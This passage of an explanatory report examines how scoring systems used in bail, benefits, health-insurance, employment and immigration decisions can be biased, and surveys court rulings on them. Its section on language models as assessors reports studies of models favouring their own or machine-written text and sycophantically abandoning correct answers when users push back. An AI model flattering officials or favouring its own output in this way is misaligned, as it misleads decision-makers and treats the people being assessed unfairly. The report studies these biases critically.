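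The researchers tested the framework, though they did not build a triage score, on a randomised trial in Utah with 9,855 cases, in which judges saw the PSA in only some cases. Whether judges did better with the PSA depended on the assumed costs. Judges without it were harsher, so the more harm one attributes to cash bail, the more often the PSA improves the result. Adding a little regret also favoured the PSA, but the effect faded as regret grew, because the formula also penalised releasing people whom bail would have kept from being rearrested. For many combinations of costs, the data did not clearly show whether judges did better with or without the PSA. A claim that a score "improves decisions" is therefore incomplete without the assumed costs.

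Imai and colleagues acknowledge that with only two possible decisions and two outcomes, one can capture the effect of regret by changing the ordinary costs. Regret makes a mathematical difference only when there are more options, such as release, low bail, high bail and detention.

Their estimates also assume that the researchers saw everything that influenced the judges. Otherwise they could not separate the effects of bail from differences between defendants that the judges already knew about. That assumption was plausible in Utah, where judges made these first decisions from files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those files. It would be much less plausible in the running example, where the man's answers in court could sway the judge without appearing in any file.

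## How can a scoring system be partial?

Testing a score for bias can justify relying on it more, but testers need to know where bias can come from. Software has no interests of its own, so any bias comes from the people who pay for it, adjust it or choose what it predicts, or from the records and text that developers train it on.

### Paying by the refusal

Original Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and some disabled people, has paid for most procedures without requiring doctors to ask permission first. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six technology companies use AI to help review requests for about a dozen kinds of treatment, such as steroid injections for pain and implanted nerve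 stimulators. A doctor can skip the request, but then the same company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

CMS pays each company a share of the money its refusals save. As CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) sets out the method, a company's income from one kind of treatment is:

payment = share × refusals that stick × average past claim × (1 − baseline refusal rate) × quality adjustment

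A refusal sticks if no paid claim follows it. The baseline is the proportion of claims that Medicare's regular contractors used to refuse as medically unnecessary. CMS deducts it because CMS would have saved that money anyway. If a doctor resubmits a refused request within 120 days and the company refuses again, CMS pays only once. It takes the payment back if an appeal succeeds. The version history in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) shows that CMS amended the payment method in December 2025, so the exact terms may now differ.

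Suppose the share is 10%, the average claim is $1,000 and the baseline is 3%. A refusal that sticks earns the company $97, and an approval earns it nothing. Poor quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%, according to CMS records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for them. A company with 10,000 refusals that stick would earn $970,000, and could make up for even a 10% cut by refusing about 1,100 more requests. If it loses an appeal, it loses the $97, which leaves it no worse off than if it had approved the request. The rule therefore removes the reward for a wrong refusal only when somebody appeals, and it adds no penalty.

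CMS maintains that its payment method discourages wrong refusals. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, and CMS can withhold payments from a company that performs poorly or expel it from the pilot. According to a question-and-answer sheet on Warren County's website, the companies also pay for handling resubmissions, which gives them a reason to decide correctly the first time. CMS audits decisions for errors in both directions, as Breyer recommended in *Glenn*, although the resulting cut in pay is small. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* doubt that the clinicians offer much protection, arguing that busy reviewers often defer to the AI.

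CMS's request for applications also points out that doctors whom Medicare pays for each procedure have an incentive to perform too many. That justifies checking their requests, but not paying the checker for each refusal. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) explained in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026) that CMS pays its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews. CMS could have paid the technology companies the same way, much as Ohio could have paid the mayor in *Tumey* a salary.

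The companies' refusal rates vary widely. EFF found that Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington, refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions". CMS later made Virtix submit a corrective action plan, but for missing the 72-hour limit on decisions, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). In Ohio, Innovaccer told the Ohio State Medical Association that it was approving about 80% of cases. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) gives an early approval rate of 62% for Texas. The companies are all paid under the same formula, so the incentive alone cannot explain these differences. Doctors in different states may be sending in different kinds of request.

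HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study by Neprash and Barnett that compared the six states with the rest of the country. In the program's first six months, visits for epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and visits for the other targeted services fell by 19.5%. Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary.

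Researchers could test for partiality directly by giving a random sample of refused and approved requests to doctors who have no stake and do not know what the company decided. If the company's mistakes were mostly refusals of care that these doctors would have approved, its decisions would be biased towards saving money. The test would not show whether the bias came from the software or from the clinicians. EFF notes that little is known about the companies' AI systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has tuned them to refuse more.

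Opponents in Congress have so far failed to stop the pilot. On May 12, 2026, GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the notice launching WISeR was a rule, which the health department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO did not rule on whether the payment method was fair, but its decision helped opponents seek repeal under a special procedure for agency rules. The Senate defeated that attempt along party lines on July 16 (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Hanson gives the vote as 46–50.

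*Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a House committee voted in June to cut off the pilot's funding. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR running and expires on December 11, 2026. In mid-November the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thought another short extension was likely. Democrats, who led the repeal effort, take control of both chambers in January.

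### Changing the settings

An operator can also bias a system it already owns. When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone it may deport, an officer can often choose to detain or release the person while the case continues. Since about 2013 officers have used software called the Risk Classification Assessment. They enter facts such as the person's criminal record and family ties, and the software rates the person's risk of fleeing and danger to the public. It then makes a recommendation, which the officer and a supervisor can reject. At first it could recommend detention, recommend release, or leave the choice to a supervisor, but in 2017 ICE removed its option to recommend release.

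*Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), a class action in the federal trial court in Manhattan, revealed that from 2013 to June 2017, ICE's New York office released about 47% of the people whom the government itself had rated a low risk of both fleeing and endangering the public. From June 2017 to September 2019, it released about 3%. The judge found that the challengers would probably show that the office had stopped making the individual decisions that the immigration statute and ICE's own regulations required, and he ordered it to resume them.

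Researchers who checked only whether the risk ratings were accurate would have missed this change. The software could still correctly rate a person low risk, but it could no longer recommend release. In the running example, the county could do the same by lowering its cutoff from 4 to 0 and leaving the scoring formula unchanged. Every defendant's report would then recommend detention.

ICE's change is easy to detect for anyone who has the records. An auditor can run the same files through the old and new versions, or compare how often people with the same rating are released before and after an update. Outsiders could make that second comparison only after the New York Civil Liberties Union obtained the data through a public-records request. The fall from 47% to 3% does not measure the software's effect alone, because ICE was adopting a harsher detention policy at the time. Officers might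 have refused most releases even if the software had still recommended them. The altered setting is better evidence of what ICE wanted than of how much the software influenced its officers.

### Predicting the wrong thing

Designers can build group bias into a scoring system without wanting any particular result, because they have to choose something measurable for it to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American hospitals and insurers used to find patients who needed extra help, such as more time with nurses. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year. At the hospital studied, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors reviewed others above a lower cutoff.

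Cost is a convenient target because insurers already record it, and sick people usually cost more. But less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have more trouble getting treatment. In this hospital the gap was about $1,800 a year. Because the software used cost to measure health, it rated Black patients as healthier than equally ill white patients. Black patients at the cutoff for automatic referral had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. If the hospital had selected patients by health instead, the Black share of those automatically referred would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

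Leaving race out of the formula had not prevented the bias. The most obvious accuracy test, comparing predicted costs with later bills, would not have revealed it, because the software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. The researchers found the bias because they also had the patients' medical records and could compare each score with a different measure of need, such as blood pressure or the number of active illnesses. The software's maker confirmed the result on its own national data, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

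The Dutch tax authority's risk model could also pick up the errors of the staff who had labelled its training cases. The PSA treats all missed hearings alike, whatever the reason. A county could check the effect of this choice by asking a sample of defendants why they missed court. If people without cars often missed hearings because there was no bus, their scores would partly measure local transport, and a judge would be wrong to read a 5 as a sign that someone meant to flee.

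### The COMPAS dispute

People sometimes agree about what a system predicted and how often it was wrong, but disagree about whether it was biased. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, by Angwin, Larson and colleagues, about a commercial risk score called COMPAS. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether police charged them with a new crime within two years. Among defendants who were not charged again, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants. COMPAS had rated 47.7% of those who were charged again as low risk, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants who were charged again.

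Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant much the same for both groups. About 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk reoffended. Both sets of figures were correct. Researchers soon proved that a score generally cannot satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates.

Suppose the county's score is either high or low. In every group, 60% of people with a high score and 20% of people with a low score would miss a hearing if released. The judge jails everyone with a high score. Groups A and B each contain 100 people. In group A, 50 people would miss a hearing if released, compared with 30 in group B.

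| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 75 people (45 would miss, 30 would attend) | 25 people (15 would miss, 10 would attend) |
| Low score | 25 people (5 would miss, 20 would attend) | 75 people (15 would miss, 60 would attend) |
| False positive rate | 30 of 50, or 60% | 10 of 70, or 14% |
| False negative rate | 5 of 50, or 10% | 15 of 30, or 50% |

A high score means exactly the same thing in both groups. Yet a person in group A who would have come to court is more than four times as likely to go to jail as such a person in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the general relation:

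FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the proportion of the group who would miss a hearing, and PPV is the proportion of people with a high score who would miss one. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but a different p, their false positive rates must differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores with many levels. The conflict disappears only if the groups have the same p or the score never makes a mistake.

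A judge could equalise the false positive rates in the example by treating the groups differently. To bring group A's rate down to 14%, she would have to release about three-quarters of the high scorers in group A while jailing everyone in group B with the same score. Group A's false negative rate would then rise from 10% to 79%. If the groups were racial, she would also probably violate the US constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

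The two standards suit different purposes. A judge who applies the threshold formula needs a given score to indicate the same risk in every group, because otherwise she would unknowingly use a stricter threshold for one group. A defendant who would have come to court cares about his chance of being jailed anyway, which is the false positive rate. A system with unequal error rates burdens one group more, but it is not necessarily partial, since the groups' different rates of missed hearings may explain some or all of the gap.

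Those rates need checking too, because COMPAS's critics and defenders both relied on new charges, which depend on whom the police stop as well as on who breaks the law. If police arrest Black offenders more readily than white offenders, a score can look equally accurate for both groups while overstating the danger from Black defendants. More data of the same kind will not reveal this. An auditor would need a measure that depends less on police decisions, such as victims' reports. Missed hearings also depend less on the police because the court records them, although clerks and judges still choose when to issue a warrant.

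### Language models as assessors

Agencies can also use a large language model to grade an application or recommend a decision. Such a model can pick up a preference from its training text or from people's ratings of its answers, even if nobody programmed one into it.

One of these preferences is for machine-written text. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave models two descriptions of the same kind of item (consumer products, scientific papers or films), one written by a person and one by a language model, and asked which item to choose. The models chose the item with the machine-written description more often than human judges did. Without the human comparison, the models' preference could mean only that the machine-written descriptions were better written. The comparison doesn't fully rule this out, because people can overlook good writing too.

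Models can also favor their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models score summaries of news articles. The models scored their own summaries higher than others that human readers considered equally good. When the researchers trained a model to recognize its own writing better, it also favored that writing more. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model that the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own. A benefits office that used a model to grade appeal letters could likewise favor people who wrote their letters with that model.

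A model's tendency to agree with its user is more dangerous when the user is the official making the decision. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that AI assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned correct answers when the user questioned them. The researchers traced this partly to training, because the people who rated answers sometimes preferred agreeable ones to accurate ones. If a caseworker tells a model that a claim looks fraudulent and asks it to assess the claim, the reply partly reflects her own view. She should give it much less weight than an independent second opinion.

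A model can be biased against a group even when its statements about that group show no prejudice. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, asked models to decide hypothetical criminal trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who spoke African American English and 62.1% of those who spoke standard American English. When asked directly about Black people, the newer models mostly produced favorable descriptions. An agency that tested a model by asking it to describe different groups would have missed the bias.

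Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models do, but the methods still work. A tester changes one thing that should not matter, such as the dialect, the order of two options or the official's stated opinion, and checks whether the answer changes. The tester has to repeat each version many times because a model can give different answers to the same question. These tests find only the biases that somebody thought to look for, and a model that reads free text can react to far more features than the four facts in the PSA.

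### How a tilted system differs from a partial person

The judges in *Glenn* could not rerun MetLife's decision without its conflict of interest to see whether Wanda Glenn would have kept her benefits. A tester can do something close to that with software. The same point table gives identical files the same score, however many it has processed and whether or not an auditor is watching. A human official can hide a bias by varying the reasons from case to case, or may not know that the bias exists. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) therefore argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that software can make discrimination easier to prove, provided the law requires its makers to keep the data and records of their design choices.

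The same uniformity spreads any bias to every case. If one judge in the county is harsh, defendants who appear before other judges escape the harm, and researchers can compare her decisions with those of her colleagues. When every judge sees the same biased score, there may be no unaffected group for comparison. Changing the setting in ICE's software affected offices across the country at once, whereas a supervisor would have had to persuade or order human officers in each office to get the same result. A correction can spread just as fast, as the revised health software shows, but only if the software's owner wants to make it.

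The owner of a scoring system often has a stake in its results. The WISeR companies profit from refusals, and ICE wanted more detention, so neither had much reason to look for a bias toward those outcomes. In both cases, outsiders learned important facts only by requesting or suing for government records. Trade secrecy can hide even more, as when Northpointe's kept the defendant in *Loomis* from learning how COMPAS had weighed the facts about him. An interested owner can also choose which tests to publish, so its assurance that the system is unbiased should do little to reduce anyone else's uncertainty.

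## How have courts treated decisions made with scores?

The Wisconsin Supreme Court let Eric Loomis's prison sentence stand, although he could not inspect the formula behind his COMPAS scores. Many people in later cases won, usually because nobody had given them a way to check the score or because the person responsible for the decision had left it to the software. They rarely won by proving that a score was wrong.

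The cases differ in what the person stood to lose, what evidence there was about errors, whether there were signs of partiality, and how far the court deferred to the score or to the people who used it.

### A risk score at sentencing

Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with COMPAS scores that put Loomis at high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk scores. He imposed six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

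In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information. He could not test the score's accuracy without knowing the formula. The court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge and could check the 21 answers it listed about his past, such as his 12 arrests. He could therefore correct a wrong fact but not find out whether the program gave an arrest too much weight.

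The evidence about errors was mixed. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A second California study, in 2010, concluded that COMPAS was reliable, although the tool's violence scale fell short of the usual standard. Wisconsin had not finished testing the tool on its own population. The court also cited ProPublica's findings about race, but said it could not evaluate any of this research.

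The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS risk scores within limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the determining factor in deciding whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing the scores must include warnings that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether they disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk. It must also warn that no study has validated the tool for Wisconsin's population and that its makers did not design it for sentencing.

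The Wisconsin Supreme Court found that the judge had given the scores "little or no weight", and cited his later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without them. But at sentencing he had told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community, and had named the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation. His later statement may be correct, but nobody can test it by repeating the hearing without the scores.

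The warnings also give no indication of how wrong a score may be, or in which direction, so a judge cannot work out how far to discount it. She might ignore a good score if she takes the warnings seriously, or stop noticing them after reading them many times.

Loomis's main complaint would not apply to the score at the detention hearing, because anyone can look up how the PSA assigns points. The county's policy of recommending detention for every score above 4 is harder to reconcile with the ruling, which forbids using a score to decide whether someone goes to prison. But that limit applies only to sentencing in Wisconsin courts.

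### Teachers in Houston

From 2011, Houston's school district rated its teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which compared the growth in their students' test results with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software that it kept secret even from the district. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers whose scores it classed as ineffective, and it judged principals on whether the district met that goal.

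In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), nine teachers and their union sued the district, and a federal magistrate judge accepted that most of the teachers had a constitutionally protected interest in their jobs. The district admitted that it did not audit the scores and that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher. The district would not promptly correct a mistake in one score, because SAS would have to rerun the whole district's results at extra cost, and the rerun could change every other teacher's score.

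The judge compared the case with *Banks v. FAA* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeal court overturned the dismissals. He thought the teachers had a better argument, since laboratories have established ways to detect cocaine, while experts dispute whether test scores can measure good teaching. He did not order SAS to reveal its software. He wrote that if a secret formula was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy and keep the trade secrets protected.

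The teachers' challenge to the scores' accuracy failed. They said that the scores were unstable and biased against certain teachers, who, according to Education Week (2017), included those teaching English-language learners and high-achieving students. But the law requires only a rational connection between the scores and the district's aim of employing effective teachers. One of the teachers' experts accepted that the scores were correlated with effectiveness, if defined as growth in test results. The judge held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" that produce only marginal results. He deferred to the district on whether the scores measured anything useful, but not on whether teachers must be able to check their own scores.

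The pressure on principals helped the teachers, though it was not a separate ground of the decision. The district claimed that hearing officers could give the score whatever weight they chose. The judge found this unbelievable, given the district's goal of removing low scorers.

His ruling only allowed the procedural claim to go to trial, and the two sides settled in October 2017. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores and to pay $237,000 towards the cost of the lawsuit.

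### Home care in Idaho and Arkansas

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities an annual budget for care, so that they can live at home or in the community rather than in an institution. An assessor filled in a form about each person's needs, and a program calculated the budget from the answers. One woman's calculation began at $24,476.75. The program subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of where she lived, and made further adjustments for her other answers.

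When the state cut people's budgets, its notices did not explain why. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge examined how the state had built the program that set the budgets. The state had started with 3,512 people's records but could use only 733, because the rest were wrong or incomplete. One record listed a budget of $24 million. The state itself estimated that the program gave too little to up to 15% of participants, or about 540 of roughly 3,600 people. It had never checked the actual number, and it had not updated the program each year, though it knew it should.

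Staff could reconsider a budget until the state abolished that step, and they raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. This figure shows how much difference human review made, although, like the appeal figures in *Mathews*, it is not an error rate. After the state removed the step, a hearing officer could send a disputed case back but could not change the budget.

The state answered that the average participant spent less than the program allowed. The judge replied that hundreds of budgets could be inadequate even if the average was good. The ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* quotes his holding that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights". The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho also ordered the state to plan how to show participants every part of the assessment they needed to challenge a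 cut. Under a settlement proposed in *K.W. et al v. Armstrong et al*, an outside consultant would help design a new tool, with advice from participants.

The judge in *K.W.* engaged with evidence of error more than judges did in the other American cases here. He criticized the bad data and missing tests, not the state's interest in saving money. The errors mattered because they made the appeal process "vitally important", in his words, and that process could not correct them.

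Arkansas courts blocked the state from using the program that found no "foot problems" in an amputee. Disabled residents alleged that the program had cut their hours of care by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the cuts because the residents faced irreparable harm and would probably win. In May 2018 a trial judge barred the agency from using the formula until it had properly adopted rules for it. He ruled that the agency had given the public too little notice before applying the formula to about 8,000 people, Associated Press (2018) reported.

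That ground did not concern the formula's accuracy, so a more careful agency could have lawfully adopted the same formula. The federal Medicaid agency trusted the formula more than it trusted the nurses who used to set the hours. One of its officials told Arkansas that it "may not use nurse discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, and that the agency would not approve a method as subjective as professional judgment. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says it won approval for its home-care programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. A regulator that insists on objectivity can force an agency to rely on a score even when the agency's own staff can see that the score is wrong.

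### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. The system compared claimants' records with their employers' and treated many mismatches as signs of fraud. It sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people had stopped using, and recorded a finding of fraud if they did not answer in time. The agency then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of four times the amount, and took both from people's wages and tax refunds.

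The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015 and later reviewed its past findings. Of the 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement, 85% were wrong. Another 22,589 involved some human work, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap is not an exact measure of how much the staff helped. But 44% is far too high an error rate for fraud accusations, and it shows that involving a person does not make a finding reliable. The agency also had a financial interest in finding fraud, because the penalties went into a fund that helped pay for its work.

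In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people could claim money from the state for a breach of their constitutional right to due process. The plaintiffs alleged that the agency had taken their property without proper notice or a chance to answer. The state then settled for $20 million. MiDAS's error rate shows why the missing safeguards mattered so much, but the claim would have been available even if the system had been right more often.

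### Cigna's button

American health insurers must follow the terms of the plans they administer. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Six patients alleged that Cigna instead used a program called PxDx, which picked out claims that did not match preset criteria so that doctors could refuse them in batches. They said Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

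Cigna replied that its doctors did make the decisions. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna Corporation* (2025), a federal judge in California assumed, without deciding, that the most deferential standard of review applied to Cigna's reading of the plan. Even under that standard, an insurer's reading fails if it conflicts with the plan's plain language. The judge held that Cigna's reading did, because it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also let a claim proceed under a California law that allows only licensed health professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary.

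The judge ruled on the pleadings on March 30, 2025, before any trial, so he had to treat the patients' allegations as true. He did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had spent 1.2 seconds on a claim. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money, but he gave them a chance to try again.

Three of the six patients also lost their challenge to PxDx, at least for now, because they could not show that Cigna had used it on their claims. A Cigna doctor swore that everyone refused through PxDx gets a separate letter, and that these three had not received one. The patients suspected that Cigna hid its use of the program but had no evidence. A person who does not know that a company used software to refuse her claim will struggle to challenge the refusal, and usually only the company has the records.

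By September 2025, the three remaining patients and Cigna were arranging a search of Cigna's documents, along the same lines as in a parallel case in Connecticut. They agreed that Cigna could use machine-learning software to find the relevant ones. The *Stipulated Order Regarding Use of Technology Assisted Review* (2025) adopts a protocol more demanding than anything the patients had asked for when software sorted their medical claims. Cigna must disclose the search software and its general process, and give the patients a sample for checking the results.

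The alleged savings to Cigna played little part in the finding of abuse. Under *Glenn*, judges must count an insurer's conflict of interest as a factor, but this judge did not need it, because a reading that contradicted the plan would fail under any degree of deference. As in *Roggenkamp*, the finding went against Cigna because it had apparently not followed the plan's terms.

### Europe: secret models and symbolic reviewers

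The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine data from many public bodies and flag people to investigate for benefit and tax fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind it for violating the right to private life. The government had refused to disclose the risk model, and people did not learn that the system had flagged them. Officials had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods, and the court saw a danger of discrimination. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated or made many errors, because nobody outside the government could check. The Wisconsin court, by contrast, upheld Loomis's sentence even though he could not examine how his score was calculated.

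The English Court of Appeal took a similar approach in *Bridges* (2020). South Wales Police had used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected that the cameras had scanned him while he was shopping and at a protest. The court thought the effect on him was negligible and saw no clear evidence that the software was biased. But it found that the police had too much freedom to choose whom to put on the list and where to place the cameras. They had also never tried to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities, as their legal duty to consider equality required.

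The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential. The court found that understandable, but held that it did not excuse the police from their own duty. The court also held that having an officer check every match was not enough, because people also make mistakes when they identify faces. A public body in England therefore cannot simply trust software it buys when the seller withholds such details.

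In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on scores that one company sells to another. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. EU law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA said that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman could not have learned the reasons from either company, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA denied deciding anything.

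In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice considered what such a company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing her a complex formula would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests. *Loomis* offers no such option, because the judge knew no more about the formula than the defendant did.

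A court can also examine a company's claim that a person made the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the deactivations, but the court was not convinced that the staff's role was much more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what they knew or that they had spoken to the drivers. Uber's automated deactivations also led to a fine in 2026.

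### Canada: reviewing the officer

The Federal Court of Canada asked much less about the software in *Haghshenas* (2023). An Iranian man applied for a work permit to start an elevator business, and an immigration officer refused because the officer was not satisfied that he would leave Canada afterwards. The immigration department uses a tool called Chinook to display applications in a spreadsheet, and says the tool does not make decisions. The applicant argued that the court could not find the refusal reasonable without an explanation of how the tool affected results. The judge held that any use of artificial intelligence was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision. He reviewed the officer's reasons and upheld the refusal.

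The applicant had little evidence that Chinook had influenced his case, so the result may well be right. If applied generally, though, the court's reasoning leaves open the gap that the Court of Justice closed in *SCHUFA*, because an officer who follows a tool's suggestion can still write reasons that look reasonable. *Vavilov* requires reasons to reflect the stakes, but this protects people only if the reasons describe how the officer actually decided.

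### Presuming that computers work

Courts have sometimes trusted machines by default. English law once required prosecutors who relied on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, after the Law Commission advised that it was impractical. Courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it does not.

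The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Prosecutors used Horizon's figures as evidence that money was missing, so the figures had the same role in court as scores, although Horizon was not a scoring system. Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office prosecuted about 700 of the people who ran its branches, charging them with theft, fraud or false accounting. One of them, Seema Misra, was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in 2010 over an alleged shortfall of about £74,000. The presumption required defendants like her to produce evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that might have contained it.

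The Post Office was also a highly partial prosecutor, because it claimed to be the victim, investigated the alleged crimes itself, and collected the supposed losses from the people it accused. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. In *Hamilton* (2021) the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew about the system's problems. Parliament cancelled hundreds more by statute in May 2024.

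A presumption that computers work saves time when nobody has a serious reason to doubt them, as with a clock or a till, but it is dangerous when the party relying on the computer has an interest in the result and controls the evidence of faults. The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on replacing the presumption from January to April 2025.

American judges are considering a rule that would make a party that offers a program's output as evidence prove that the output is reliable. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's opinion to rest on enough facts and on reliable methods, properly applied, but a lawyer might avoid that test by offering a program's output without an expert. The proposed Rule 707 would hold such output to the same standard, except when it comes from simple scientific instruments. Public comment closed in February 2026. The rule still has to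 go through several stages, including the Supreme Court and Congress, and could not take effect before December 2027.

Even then it would not help the man at the detention hearing, because the federal rules of evidence do not apply to bail decisions or sentencing. Wisconsin has a similar exception for sentencing, so the court in *Loomis* did not consider whether COMPAS would be reliable enough for a trial. So the strictest tests of machine evidence do not cover some of the hearings that use risk scores most.

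### Software that writes the record

A court that reviews an agency's decision usually sees only the file, and software can shape the file without producing a score. The state examiners who first decide Social Security disability claims use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). They enter a finding at each legal step, in order, and the program assembles the findings into an explanation for the file. If the claimant appeals, an administrative law judge considers that explanation with the other evidence. A federal court may later ask whether the record contains substantial evidence for the judge's decision.

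The program helps examiners avoid skipping steps, and a later reader can see which findings they made. But it can make a hurried decision look thorough, because an examiner can answer every prompt without reading the medical evidence carefully. A court that defers because the explanation is orderly may be mistaking the form's design for careful review.

Standard text from software has caused this kind of problem in disability appeals. In *Bjornson v. Astrue* (2012), Judge Posner criticised a template passage that appeared in many administrative law judges' decisions. Under it, a claimant's account of her symptoms was not credible where it conflicted with the judge's finding about what work she could do. Posner called this backwards, because the judge should decide whether to believe her before deciding how much she can work. His court noticed the fault because the passage was badly written,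 but a better template might have hidden the same lack of thought.

### Which factor decided the cases?

| Case | At stake | Errors shown | Sign of partiality | Treatment of the score or its user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | Prison | Mixed studies, none from Wisconsin | Disputed racial differences | Score allowed, with limits and warnings |
| Houston teachers | Jobs | Nobody could check the scores | Principals judged on removing low scorers | Deference on usefulness, none on secrecy |
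| *K.W.* (Idaho) | Care at home | Up to 15% of budgets too low | Not the basis of the criticism | Little deference |
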